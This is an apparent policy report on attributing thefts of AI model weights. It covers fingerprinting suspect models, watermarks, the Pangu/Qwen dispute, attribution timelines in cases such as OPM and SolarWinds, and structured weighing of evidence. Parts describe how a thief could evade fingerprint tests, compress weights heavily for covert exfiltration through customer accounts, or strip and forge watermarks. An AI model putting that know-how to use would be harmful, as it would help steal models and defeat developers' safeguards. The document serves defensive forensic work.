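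Most of the models in these collections had a parent to find, so a developer that tested every chatbot on the internet would get a larger share of false alarms, for the same reason that screening 1,000 employees flags mostly innocent people. False alarms are less of a problem for a developer that already suspects one particular model. When the researchers named a single possible parent in advance, nearly all the accusations were correct.

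Heavy retraining can change a stolen model's answers so much that the test misses the connection. Mild compression should matter less, because it seldom changes the most likely first token. Evasion is the larger weakness. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect model's owner does not try to fool the test, and so does *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that needs only text from the suspect. The owner of a stolen model could mix in answers from another model or slightly randomise the stolen model's answers. A negative result from a chat service is therefore weak evidence of innocence.

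### Text without a model

If investigators have only a text, they can test whether it was produced independently of the developer's model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the model's training documents. Models tend to memorize later documents better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the documents at random, a text produced independently of the model should be no more likely to resemble later documents than earlier ones. If a large collection of texts resembles the later documents more, the developer's model probably contributed to it.

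Matching texts to the stolen model usually requires a lot of text or training several models for comparison, so a single leaked memo will rarely be enough. Even if the texts match, a customer could have produced them through the developer's ordinary service. The method is more useful for an unreleased model, which few outsiders should be able to use. Even then, the writer may have used the model without having the weights, like the contractors who used Mythos Preview through a misused key.

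### Compressed copies

Thieves have a good reason to alter the weights before they take them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief could shrink a model 16 to 100 times with little loss. A thief can discard much more than ordinary compression does because the compressed model doesn't have to run efficiently and only has to become useful again after some retraining.

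The method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a list of standard patterns. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way. Brown and colleagues reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of its original training. Its MMLU score fell from 56.5 percent before compression to 54.9 percent after retraining. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the compressed weights still held most of the model's knowledge.

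The evidence for higher compression is weaker. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent when compressed to 1.5 bits per weight, though it had much less retraining. The researchers suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, because its compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but they did not test how well the compressed model worked.

Compression matters most when the thief has to hide the transfer. Brown and colleagues imagine one who controls 200,000 customer accounts and conceals pieces of a GPT-4-sized model in the text and images that those accounts receive. On their assumptions, the theft would take

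28.8 trillion bits ÷ (12.24 million × 200,000 × 0.1 bits a day) ≈ 118 days

without compression, and less than four days if the thief shrank the model 32-fold. The three terabytes in the invented case would shrink to about 188 gigabytes at 16-fold compression, and at 10 megabytes per second would leave in a little over five hours instead of three and a half days. Investigators should therefore also look for transfers much smaller than the model. Compressing the weights on the victim's machines takes a lot of computing, which may leave traces of its own.

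### A different mark in each copy

Brown and colleagues also tested a forensic watermark, a mark in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. Their watermark holds 128 bits, enough to record the time and the server or data centre. An error-correcting code adds spare bits so the developer can still read the message if some bits flip. A secret pattern then spreads each bit over many randomly chosen weights.

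Each weight changes so little that someone without the secret pattern sees nothing unusual. If the developer spreads one bit over 10,000 weights, each moves by 0.06 of the layer's standard deviation, the usual spread of its weights. To read the bit, the developer gives each of these weights its plus or minus sign from the pattern and adds them up. The mark contributes 10,000 × 0.06 = 600 standard deviations to the sum, while the ordinary values largely cancel and contribute about √10,000 = 100.

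Computing the mark for one layer took a tenth of a second on a single graphics processor. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, less than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong and the whole message was still readable. But 1.2 million tokens is very little, and in the same paper Brown and colleagues used over 800 times as many to restore their compressed model. The fine-tuning test does not show that the mark would survive extreme compression, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. They call the watermark cheap and effective. It does take little compute, but there is not yet enough evidence to rely on it against a state that knows it is there.

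Marking each copy differently would let the developer trace a stolen one to its source. In the invented case, suppose the developer had put different marks in the copies held by the training team, the evaluation team and the administrators. If the disk in the Netherlands contains the evaluation team's mark with the time 18:00 on 4 March, investigators know which copy leaked and that it left after that time. They can then ask who had access to it. The mark does not prove that anyone on that team was responsible, since an intruder could have reached the same server.

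A thief with two differently marked copies can subtract one from the other to find the weights that differ, so the developer should design the marks to account for this comparison. It should also keep the secret pattern from staff who handle the weights. Otherwise, an insider could take one team's copy and put another team's mark in it to frame that team. The developer could also plant different triggers in each copy, since it cannot read a mark in the weights of a stolen model that is available only as a chat service.

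### Pangu Pro and Qwen

A July 2025 dispute between Huawei and an anonymous accuser shows how hard it can be to agree on whether two models match, even when both are public. On 30 June Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model whose 72 billion weights are divided among "experts", only some of which process each token. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights, so the group was accusing Huawei of undisclosed copying, not of breaking in.

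Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's four attention matrices, which help a model relate words to each other, and plotted four curves per model. The curves of Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927, while most other pairs of models were between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in models that openly descend from one another, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had built from an ordinary one. zhangxinyue (2025) reports in TMTPost that Huawei's published code also contained a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team.

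Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said that it had not made the model by further training another company's model, and that Pangu Pro was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab admitted using others' open-source code but said it had followed the rules. Its use of that code would explain the copyright notice, which is evidence of copied code, not copied weights.

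The fingerprint has more serious weaknesses. It reduces a matrix of millions of weights to a single number per layer, so each curve has only a few dozen points. Neighbouring points are probably similar, which makes a high correlation less surprising than an ordinary significance test would suggest. Two teams with similar designs and training methods might also get similar curves without sharing any weights. Yoon and colleagues compared only twelve models, too few to rule this out, and correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9. If Alibaba trained those models separately, similar methods alone can produce a correlation almost as high as the one the paper treats as compelling evidence.

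Other researchers' tests of the method gave mixed results. It detected 99.2 percent of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used. At the same rate, it detected only 75 percent on the 150 pairs that Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) assembled for *AWM*, a rival fingerprint, according to Wizwand's leaderboard *Model Fingerprinting on Model Fingerprinting Dataset All*. The method clearly detects something real, but a correlation of 0.927 cannot support the paper's further charge that Huawei fabricated its technical report.

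The accuser was also hard to question. The paper lists six names, yet its author reportedly claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and somebody later deleted the analysis from GitHub, according to The Decoder. The paper also gives two different figures for Pangu's training data, 13 and 15 trillion tokens. These problems don't make the correlation wrong, and Huawei's denial was no proof either. Training logs and early versions of the model would have been a more convincing answer. The February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper still lists Pangu Pro under "models of unclear origin".

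At least anybody could download both models and try a better test. After a real theft, the developer will not want to publish its weights, so outsiders would have to trust the developer's comparison. The suspect could object that the developer took the suspect's model, trained it a little and passed off the result as the original. *SELF* counts such false claims among the attacks that a fingerprint must withstand. A developer can prepare for this by depositing dated hashes of its weights and a sealed list of triggers with a neutral party. A laboratory that both sides accept could then run the comparison without publishing either model.

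### Stolen or distilled

A distilled model may imitate the original so well that comparing their answers links the two. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation in September 2026, so investigators should expect to encounter such models. A suspect model may even give the original's name when asked who made it, but this is poor evidence of theft, because a model can learn the name from the answers it trained on or from chatbot conversations on the web.

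| Evidence | If the suspect copied the weights | If the suspect distilled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight test | Strong match | No match, if the new model started from its own random numbers |
| Secret trigger | Usually works unless somebody removed it | Very unlikely to work |
| Ordinary answers | Similar | Often similar |
| Name it gives | May be the original's | May be the original's |
| Developer's records | Access to the weight files and a large transfer | Many questions from customer accounts |

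Comparing weights is the best way to tell a stolen model from a distilled one. Zhu and colleagues explicitly treat a model distilled from another's answers as independent if it started from its own random initial weights. If investigators can test the suspect model only through a chat service, they should include known distilled models among the controls. If the suspect resembles the original no more than these controls do, investigators have no reason to prefer theft as the explanation.

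A thief can also combine the two methods by running the stolen weights in private and training a new model on the outputs. The new model would appear independent in a weight test, and the developer would have no customer records of the distillation. Therefore, even if a weight test shows that a model is not a copy, its owner may still have had a copy of the stolen weights.

### Who holds the model and who took it

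A match shows that somebody has the weights or a model derived from them, but not who took them. In the invented case, if the private laboratory's chat service answered the secret triggers, the laboratory might have ordered the theft, bought the model later or received it from the ministry. A watermark would help little because it records only where the copy came from. Investigators would have to look for payments and messages between the laboratory, the ministry and the security company.

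If a state runs the model only in secret, the developer has nothing to test and cannot tell whether the stolen copy still exists.

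## How long attribution takes: OPM, SolarWinds and other cases

There is no confirmed theft of model weights to measure, so the best guide to how long attribution takes is older cases in which the US government eventually blamed a state. In the seven cases below, an American official first blamed a state on the record between 25 days and nearly three and a half years after the attack was discovered. Technical difficulty explains only part of this range. Officials were sometimes privately sure within weeks or months but kept quiet for much longer, so the time to private certainty and the time to a public statement have to be measured separately.

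### The OPM breach

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps personnel files for the US government, and in 2014 it also held background checks on applicants for security clearances. *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff after a year-long inquiry, is the fullest public account of how OPM lost them. Krebs on Security (2016) sets out the report's timeline.

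On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. The two agencies decided to watch the intruder, whom the report calls Hacker X1, to learn what X1 was after. On 7 May, while they were watching, a second intruder, whom the report calls Hacker X2, logged in with the credentials of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks. Meanwhile, X1 got close to the clearance files and installed software that recorded what database administrators typed. OPM removed X1 on 27 May in an operation it called the "Big Bang" and believed that its network was clean, but X2 still had access.

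X2 copied the background investigations in July and August 2014 and 4.2 million personnel records in December, then began copying fingerprints on 26 March 2015. The thieves got background files on 21.5 million people, which recorded debts, drug use and psychiatric treatment, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The CIA ran its own background checks, so an American diplomat in Beijing who was missing from OPM's files might well be a spy. The CIA reportedly withdrew several officers from the embassy there.

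OPM discovered X2 on 15 April 2015, 343 days after the KeyPoint login. A security engineer examining encrypted traffic noticed a program posing as part of McAfee's antivirus software, which OPM did not use. The program was contacting opmsecurity.org, which was not an OPM site. Somebody had registered the domain a year earlier under the name "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name, according to Dark Reading (2016). The program hid PlugX, a remote-control tool that Chinese-speaking groups had used before.

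A private firm had come across the same intruders two months earlier. In February 2015 ThreatConnect was studying a breach at the health insurer Anthem when it noticed the domain opm-learning.org, whose registration also used comic-book names, including "tony stark", Iron Man's real name. It listed the domain in a public blog post. If OPM had searched its traffic for the domain in early March, it might have caught X2 before the theft of the fingerprints began. But OPM may not have had the records to search. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, complained that it had not been logging its network activity.

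The malware linked the OPM breaches to China, but less clearly to a particular group. Investigators found Sakula, a rare program for controlling computers remotely. Sources told Reuters in June 2015 that the Anthem intruders had also used Sakula, and security researchers had tied the Anthem breach to a group affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The House report, however, attributes the Anthem breach to a different group from the two it names for OPM. It says that Axiom was probably behind the 2014 OPM breach and Deep Panda behind the 2015 one, and that the two groups used similar malware, servers and methods.

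Both accounts of the Anthem breach could be right about the evidence if several groups got Sakula from one supplier. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, quoted in *Chinese national arrested in Los Angeles on U.S. hacking charge* (Menn, 2017), took roughly this view. He said that several groups could have used Sakula, but that all its known targets would have interested the Chinese government.

### Three years between knowing and saying

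On 25 June 2015, 71 days after the discovery of the OPM breach, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" (Garamone 2015, *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue*). He was answering a question after a speech, and Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China ‘leading suspect’ in OPM breach* describes the remark as somewhat offhand. He also said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". Until then, no administration official had publicly named a suspect.

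Hodgson, Shokh and Balk (2022), in *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar*, a RAND study that draws on interviews with former officials, report that the government quickly attributed the OPM breach to China internally by matching the intruders' methods with those of earlier Chinese operations. Former officials may remember the decision as easier than it was, but a July 2015 Washington Post article, republished by SBS as *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, also reported that officials privately thought the forensic evidence left little doubt. The article appeared 97 days after the breach was discovered, so officials took no longer than that to reach this view.

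The same article reported that the White House had decided not to accuse China formally, partly because it would have had to reveal how it knew. OPM published the full extent of the breach on 9 July, during the final negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, and people who had discussed the matter with US officials told The Daily Beast that the timing complicated any accusation against China.

According to Hodgson and colleagues, senior American officials told their Chinese counterparts in private that they held China responsible, and that the United States was considering sanctions over Chinese hacking in general. China denied responsibility but quickly sent a high-level delegation to Washington. At a summit that September, the two presidents agreed that neither government would take part in stealing intellectual property for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover espionage against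 government systems, so it would not have prohibited the OPM breach.

The House report did not publicly settle who was responsible either. Chaffetz said the attack had come from overseas, but Dark Reading notes that the committee did not say from where. According to the House Oversight Committee, OPM answered none of its requests completely and on time before the committee issued a subpoena in February 2016, and US-CERT took almost four months to produce its records. OPM also returned a contractor's forensic device with all the data deleted. The committee could not fully establish how the intruders had got in, largely because OPM had recorded so little. As with Storm-0558, investigators could still name a likely culprit.

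A 2017 arrest led to a conviction of someone who supplied a tool that the OPM intruders also used, but the case did not establish who used it at OPM. Officers detained Yu Pingan, a teacher from Shanghai, at Los Angeles airport on 21 August, as the Justice Department confirmed to MeriTalk (2017). Prosecutors accused Yu of supplying the tool, Sakula, to hackers who attacked American companies, but their complaint did not mention OPM. Yu pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking and spent 18 months in detention. Reuters' *Malware broker behind U.S. hacks is now teaching computer skills in China* reported that Yu was back at a Shanghai school in 2019.

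John Bolton, then the national security adviser, finally blamed China on the record on 20 September 2018, 1,254 days after the discovery of the OPM breach. He did so in passing, mentioning "the hacking of the Office of Personnel Management by China" when asked whether a new cyber strategy threatened Americans' privacy (White House, *Press Briefing on the National Cyber Strategy*, 2018). Attorney General William Barr repeated the charge in February 2020, when he included OPM in a list of Chinese data thefts during a speech about a different breach (Barr, *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, 2020). Neither official presented evidence or said which Chinese agency was responsible. The public was by then so used to the idea that an article in Lawfare dated the government's acknowledgement to 2015.

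### SolarWinds

Attributing the SolarWinds compromise took far less time, although the intruders were harder to recognise. On 8 December 2020 the security firm FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, announced that somebody had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. Within five days it had traced the intrusion to Orion, a SolarWinds program that large organisations use to manage their networks. The intruders had been inside SolarWinds since at least September 2019, and from March 2020 they had hidden a backdoor in Orion's official updates.

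The backdoor, which FireEye called Sunburst, waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators, and disguised the contact as ordinary Orion traffic. Much of the malware was new, and the operators controlled it from servers in the United States. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, but the intruders pursued only a small share of them, which the White House later put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye found few servers or programs that it could match to earlier intrusions, so it did not name a country and gave the intruders a new cluster number, UNC2452.

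The government set up a joint group to coordinate its response on 15 December. On 18 December the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said that the Russians were pretty clearly responsible, but a day later President Trump suggested that it might have been China. On 5 January 2021, 23 days after the discovery, the FBI, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the intruder was "likely Russian in origin" and was gathering intelligence. "Likely" left considerable room for doubt, and the statement did not name a Russian agency.

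Trump may have had no particular evidence for the suggestion. But a different group of hackers, whom press reports in February 2021 described as suspected Chinese, had used another flaw in SolarWinds software to break into US government computers. As at OPM, two intruders had chosen the same victim, and investigators could easily have mistaken evidence about one for evidence about the other.

The code evidence became public only after the joint statement. On 11 January Kaspersky reported that Sunburst resembled Kazuar, an older backdoor that researchers had tentatively linked to the Russian group Turla. The two programs used similar methods to calculate how long to stay dormant and to generate an identifier for each victim, and both relied heavily on the same way of disguising text. Kaspersky offered several explanations, including a shared supplier, a programmer who had changed teams, and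 an imitation meant to mislead.

This caution was wise. On 15 April 2021 the United States formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said its intelligence agencies had high confidence in that judgement. Western governments link Turla to a different service, the FSB. An analyst who had relied on the code overlap alone would probably have blamed the wrong Russian agency.

The April statement came 123 days after the discovery and 100 days after the agencies had pointed to Russia. Some of that time probably went into identifying the SVR. But a new administration had also taken office in January, and it needed time to prepare the announcement, which included sanctions and the expulsion of Russian diplomats. Britain made a similar accusation on the same day.

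Mandiant took 16 months to merge UNC2452 into APT29, its name for a group that it associates with the SVR. It did so in April 2022, a year after the US government had equated the two.

### The intervals

Five other cases help show which of these delays are usual. In November 2014 intruders destroyed data at Sony Pictures and leaked its emails, apparently to stop the release of a comedy about North Korea's leader. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected hundreds of thousands of machines in 150 countries. In June NotPetya wiped data from banks and energy companies. That summer intruders stole the records of about 145 million Americans from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Early in 2021 intruders used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to break into tens of thousands of servers.

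| Case and state blamed | Intrusion began | Discovered | First hint on the record | State blamed on the record | Days from discovery to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures (North Korea) | September 2014 | 24 November 2014 | None known | 19 December 2014 | 25 |
| SolarWinds (Russia) | September 2019 | 13 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 | 123 |
| Microsoft Exchange (China) | 3 January 2021 | 2 March 2021 | None known | 19 July 2021 | 139 |
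| WannaCry (North Korea) | 12 May 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 27 October 2017 | 19 December 2017 | 221 |
| NotPetya (Russia) | April 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 1 July 2017 | 15 February 2018 | 233 |
| Equifax (China) | May 2017 | 29 July 2017 | None known | 10 February 2020 | 926 |
| OPM, Hacker X2 (China) | 7 May 2014 | 15 April 2015 | 25 June 2015 | 20 September 2018 | 1,254 |

The last two columns use the first attribution by a US official, except for SolarWinds, where they use the naming of the SVR. The Exchange date is the day Microsoft disclosed the attacks, which researchers had begun to notice in January. The early hints about WannaCry came from Britain, and those about NotPetya came from Ukraine, whose security service blamed Russia four days after the attack. The accusation was correct, but Ukraine was the main victim and already in conflict with Russia, so other governments had reason to wait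 for better evidence.

The median time to public attribution is 221 days, but governments were usually fairly confident of the culprit much earlier. Press reports in June 2017 described an NSA assessment that linked WannaCry to North Korea with moderate confidence. The assessment existed within about 33 days of the outbreak, and the public accusation took another 188. In November 2017, at most 156 days after the NotPetya attack, the CIA reportedly concluded with high confidence that Russian military intelligence was behind it. The United States did not say so publicly for at least another 77 days. In the OPM case, the government was certain within 97 days, then stayed silent or made only partial statements for about 1,157 more.

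The dates by which officials were privately sure come mostly from leaks, so they may have been sure earlier. The leaked judgements also differ in strength. The June assessment of WannaCry was less than certain, and officials may have used some of the next six months to improve it.

### Watching the thief's own network

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack after only 25 days. In public it cited overlapping servers and similarities to earlier North Korean malware, which many security researchers found unconvincing. Press reports in January 2015 explained the speed better, saying that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010 and could compare what it saw there with the evidence from Sony.

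An intelligence service with such access may already have the operators' messages, tools and records of what they stole, and does not have to work backwards from a rented server. In the invented case, a service that was reading the security company's internal chat in March would have known the company's name before the developer knew anything was missing.

Dutch intelligence reportedly had even closer access to Russian hackers. According to Dutch press reports from January 2018, its officers broke into the network of Cozy Bear (also called APT29) in 2014. They also took over a security camera in the corridor outside the hackers' room in Moscow and compared the faces of people going in with those of known Russian spies. In November 2014 they warned the Americans that the group was attacking the State Department. According to SBS, US investigators traced that attack, and one on the White House,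 to hackers associated with the Russian government, but officials did not say so publicly.

Access to attackers' networks is a limited basis for planning. The NSA reportedly saw early signs of the attempts on Sony but did not recognise how serious they were, so the company got no useful warning. Dutch access to a Russian group's network reportedly lasted no more than about two and a half years. It had ended long before 2020, when the same group spent most of a year in US government networks before a private company noticed. A government may also have access to the wrong network. Its spies may be watching a ministry that has given the job to a contractor, or watching established hacking units when a new one is doing the work.

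Evidence from inside the thief's network also tends to persuade only those who are allowed to see it. In the Sony case, the government decided who was responsible in less than a month, but the FBI could not easily answer sceptics without revealing the NSA's methods. The government took almost four years to show outsiders much of the evidence, which prosecutors set out in detail in September 2018 when they charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok.

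### What slows the other cases

Investigators without spies can still attribute an attack if they recognize the group behind it. Officials matched the methods used at OPM to earlier Chinese operations. Microsoft blamed the Exchange attacks on Hafnium, its name for a group working from China, the same day it disclosed them. The SolarWinds intruders used new malware and American servers, so investigators had much less to compare with earlier attacks. A careful state could take the same precautions for a single theft of model weights.

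Accusing a state jointly with allies is more persuasive but takes longer. In July 2021 the United States blamed China for the Exchange attacks together with Britain, the European Union, NATO and others, four and a half months after Microsoft had pointed to China. Each partner had to review evidence and agree to its own wording. They still differed on responsibility, as the EU said that the attacks came from Chinese territory but avoided saying that the government had ordered them.

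Criminal charges in the Equifax case took longer than the FBI's statement on Sony, but they identified individuals as well as a government. The Justice Department's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* names four members of the Chinese army's 54th Research Institute. According to the indictment, they sent their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files every day. Barr described a two-year investigation, in which prosecutors needed evidence about individuals that would stand up in court. Some of that evidence came from abroad. The charges are still allegations, and the four are unlikely ever to appear before an American judge.

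The kind of attack also affects how quickly governments name a culprit. Sony, WannaCry and NotPetya did visible damage, so victims noticed at once and governments were under pressure to respond. US officials told the Washington Post that the quick accusation in the Sony case was justified because the attack was destructive and coercive. They saw OPM as ordinary spying, which the United States also does. A former official interviewed by Hodgson and colleagues said that publicly naming a state would put the government "under pressure to take action", which gives officials a reason to wait until they have decided what to do.

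A weight theft would probably be as quiet as the OPM breach, but the victim would be a private company. According to SBS, US officials at the time treated the theft of company secrets as off limits and responded more forcefully to it than to spying on government offices. That might shorten the time between officials becoming sure who did it and publicly naming the state, but it would not help them notice the theft or identify the thief.

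### The cases missing from the table

All seven cases in the table ended with an accusation, which makes attribution look quicker than it is. The table leaves out the slowest cases because they have no end date. The Shadow Brokers case, for example, has been open for more than ten years.

The size of this error depends on how many unsolved cases there are. Adding the Shadow Brokers as an eighth case, of unknown but very long duration, raises the median only slightly, to 227 days, halfway between WannaCry and NotPetya. But if there were one unsolved case for each of the seven solved ones, and each stayed open longer than OPM's 1,254 days, the median of all 14 would be more than three years.

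Quiet espionage is especially likely to be missing from the record of public attributions. Hodgson and colleagues examined five campaigns against US government networks from the late 1990s to 2015, and in at least four of them the government made no formal public accusation at the time. They still wrote "if" when discussing Russia's responsibility for the three campaigns usually blamed on it, even though one of these, Moonlight Maze, was more than 20 years old when they wrote.

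Attribution time is counted from discovery, so it can't be measured for thefts that nobody has noticed. The intruder known as X2 worked inside OPM for 11 months while the agency was already on the alert for intruders, and the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for 15 months. If a thief copies a model's weights once and leaves, there may be no continuing traffic for an engineer to come across.

### The American agencies that coordinate and review

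Since early 2025 the US government has closed or reorganised two bodies meant to help with such cases. One is the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC), which President Obama ordered set up in February 2015, two months after the Sony attribution. It combines what the different intelligence agencies know about an attack. ODNI's official page, *CTIIC*, also describes it as the lead agency for intelligence support in significant cyber incidents.

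In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which includes the center, announced a plan to shrink itself. An ODNI fact sheet describes "refocusing" the center and moving its core functions and expertise to other parts of the office. The Cipher Brief calls this eliminating the center and warns of a return to the time before 2001, when agencies did not share information. Current and former officials told Defense One (2025) that the center was critical for sharing information within the government and with other governments.

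Some of these critics worked in the system they defend, and the work could in principle continue under another name. The risk is greatest in a case like SolarWinds, where several agencies each held part of the evidence and agreed on a joint statement in 23 days. If nobody is permanently responsible for combining the agencies' evidence, somebody has to organise that work again after each theft. Losing contacts abroad could matter just as much, because the best evidence about a weight thief may belong to an ally, as it did when the Dutch were watching Cozy Bear.

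In October 2025 the CIA turned its Center for Cyber Intelligence into a full mission center with more resources, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division*. This may improve the chances that American spies already have access to the right foreign network, but it does not replace a body that reconciles the CIA's view with those of the NSA and the FBI. The government could therefore become privately certain sooner in some cases but take longer to agree on a public statement.

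The other body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, reviewed the Storm-0558 intrusion. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that on 20 January 2025 the new administration dismissed all members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the board's. According to SecureWorld, the board had not finished investigating Salt Typhoon's break-ins at American telephone companies.

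Four Democratic senators asked the department to bring the board back, in a letter that Senator Warner's office (2025) published that May. In September, Greene (2025) argued in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that the board was "at a fork in the road" and that the administration could revive it with a better design. The original board had shortcomings. The order that created it required it to begin with SolarWinds, but it reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead.

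Losing the Cyber Safety Review Board should not slow attribution much, because the board worked after the event and did not name culprits for the government. The more likely effect is that mistakes go uncorrected for longer. Microsoft corrected its published explanation of the Storm-0558 key theft while the board was examining it. If an AI developer published a wrong account of a weight theft, it might face no comparable outside review, and investigators could spend months relying on that account.

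### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model is most valuable while it is better than anything the thief could get legally. If freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only a couple of months, as Banerjee supposes, a thief would lose the advantage of having stolen a released model after about 60 days. None of the seven attributions came within 60 days of the start of the intrusion. Even in the Sony case, the FBI's statement came about three months after the first break-in.

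The lead may be larger for an unreleased model. Suppose that outsiders need six months, or 180 days, to catch up with one. If the developer notices the theft after 58 days, as long as the Exchange attacks went on before Microsoft disclosed them, and attribution then takes the median 221 days, the remaining lead is

180 − 58 − 221 = −99 days.

Anyone could have downloaded an equally good model 99 days before the government named the thief. If the stolen model had been a full year ahead of downloadable models, the government would have named the thief 86 days before an equally good one was available. This calculation counts from the day the thief copies the weights. In the older cases, the intruders spent some of the time before discovery exploring the network, so counting from the break-in would overstate how long they had the data.

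The thief may also keep some benefits after others catch up, such as research results the model has already produced. A late accusation can still justify sanctions, but it cannot undo what the thief has already done with the model.

Private certainty may be of more practical help because it can come earlier. Once officials know who is responsible, they can warn other developers about the group and look for its servers, even if a public statement is months away. In the invented case, they might also learn where the ministry is running the model. Within 97 days of the discovery of the OPM breach, officials had little doubt that China was responsible, and they did not have to wait for Bolton's remark in 2018 to act on it.

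## Weighing the evidence and stating confidence

Most of the evidence from the network, the staff and the stolen model will fit more than one culprit. Investigators therefore need a way to combine it without favouring the suspect they thought of first.

### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts still learn a method that Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, developed for weighing evidence. He describes it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer observed that most analysts pick the answer they find most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. Usually much of it does, but the same evidence often supports other answers too. In his method, analysts list every reasonable explanation, compare each one with every item of evidence, and look for items that rule explanations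 out.

Suppose someone has stolen the weights of a Canadian developer's unreleased model. The developer's analysts narrow the suspects to state A, state B, an insider acting alone, and criminals. They have five items of evidence and fill in the table one row at a time.

| Evidence | State A | State B | Insider alone | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief copied the weights at night | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
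| The thief used a server that a group tied to state A had used before | Fits | Against | Against | Against |
| The thief spent six days searching for the weight files | Fits | Fits | Strongly against | Fits |
| The thief also copied emails about a defence contract | Fits | Fits | Against | Against |
| Eight months later, nobody has demanded a ransom or offered the model for sale | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against |

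The first row does not help identify the thief, because any thief would prefer a quiet hour. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The analysts move the row to a separate list, so a reviewer can see that they considered it.

Next they read down each column to see what counts against that explanation. An employee who worked on the model would have known where its files were, so the six-day search is strong evidence against a lone insider. Three items count against criminals, one against state B and none against state A. Items that fit an explanation matter much less, because it is easy to collect a long list of evidence that fits almost any suspect.

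The last row is about missing evidence. Heuer advises analysts to ask what they would expect to see if an explanation were true. If they don't see it, they should ask whether it never happened, whether somebody is hiding it, or whether nobody has looked. Criminals could have sold the model privately, so eight months without a public sale do not rule them out.

The analysts then check how their conclusion would change if their most important evidence were wrong. Without the server, the columns for the two states are identical. The case for blaming state A rather than the other state therefore depends entirely on that one server, so the analysts should first recheck who controlled it and when.

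The table also has no column for state B posing as state A. If the analysts add one, nothing counts against it, because an impostor would have chosen that server to implicate state A. Heuer would keep this explanation until analysts disprove it, or at least until they have searched systematically for signs of deception and found none. A well-planned deception leaves few signs, so analysts should not dismiss the possibility just because they haven't noticed any.

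The method cannot correct for a team that fills in the table to suit its favourite suspect, and simply counting objections gives weak and strong ones equal weight. Heuer accepts that analysts should not let the table determine their conclusion. It is still useful as a record of their reasoning, because a sceptical colleague can dispute one cell instead of the whole conclusion. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, include documenting the reasoning among the aims of such methods.

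### Putting numbers on the evidence

In a more precise version, which Heuer also suggests, analysts fill each cell with the probability of seeing that item if that explanation were true. They then use Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each explanation, multiplying its earlier probability by the number in its cell and dividing the result by the sum of these products for all the explanations.

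The figures below are invented. They show how learning about the server affects the Canadian analysts' initial estimate that state A had an even chance of being the thief.

| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of the server overlap if true | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 50% | 0.6 | 0.300 | 90% |
| State B | 20% | 0.1 | 0.020 | 6% |
| Insider alone | 20% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 3% |
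| Criminals | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1% |

The analysts then find that the thief's malware matches a program used by the same group. They put the probability of such a match at 0.5 if state A is the thief, 0.1 for state B, and 0.05 for an insider or criminals. If the match is independent of the server, the probability that state A is the thief becomes

(0.300 × 0.5) ÷ (0.300 × 0.5 + 0.020 × 0.1 + 0.010 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98.

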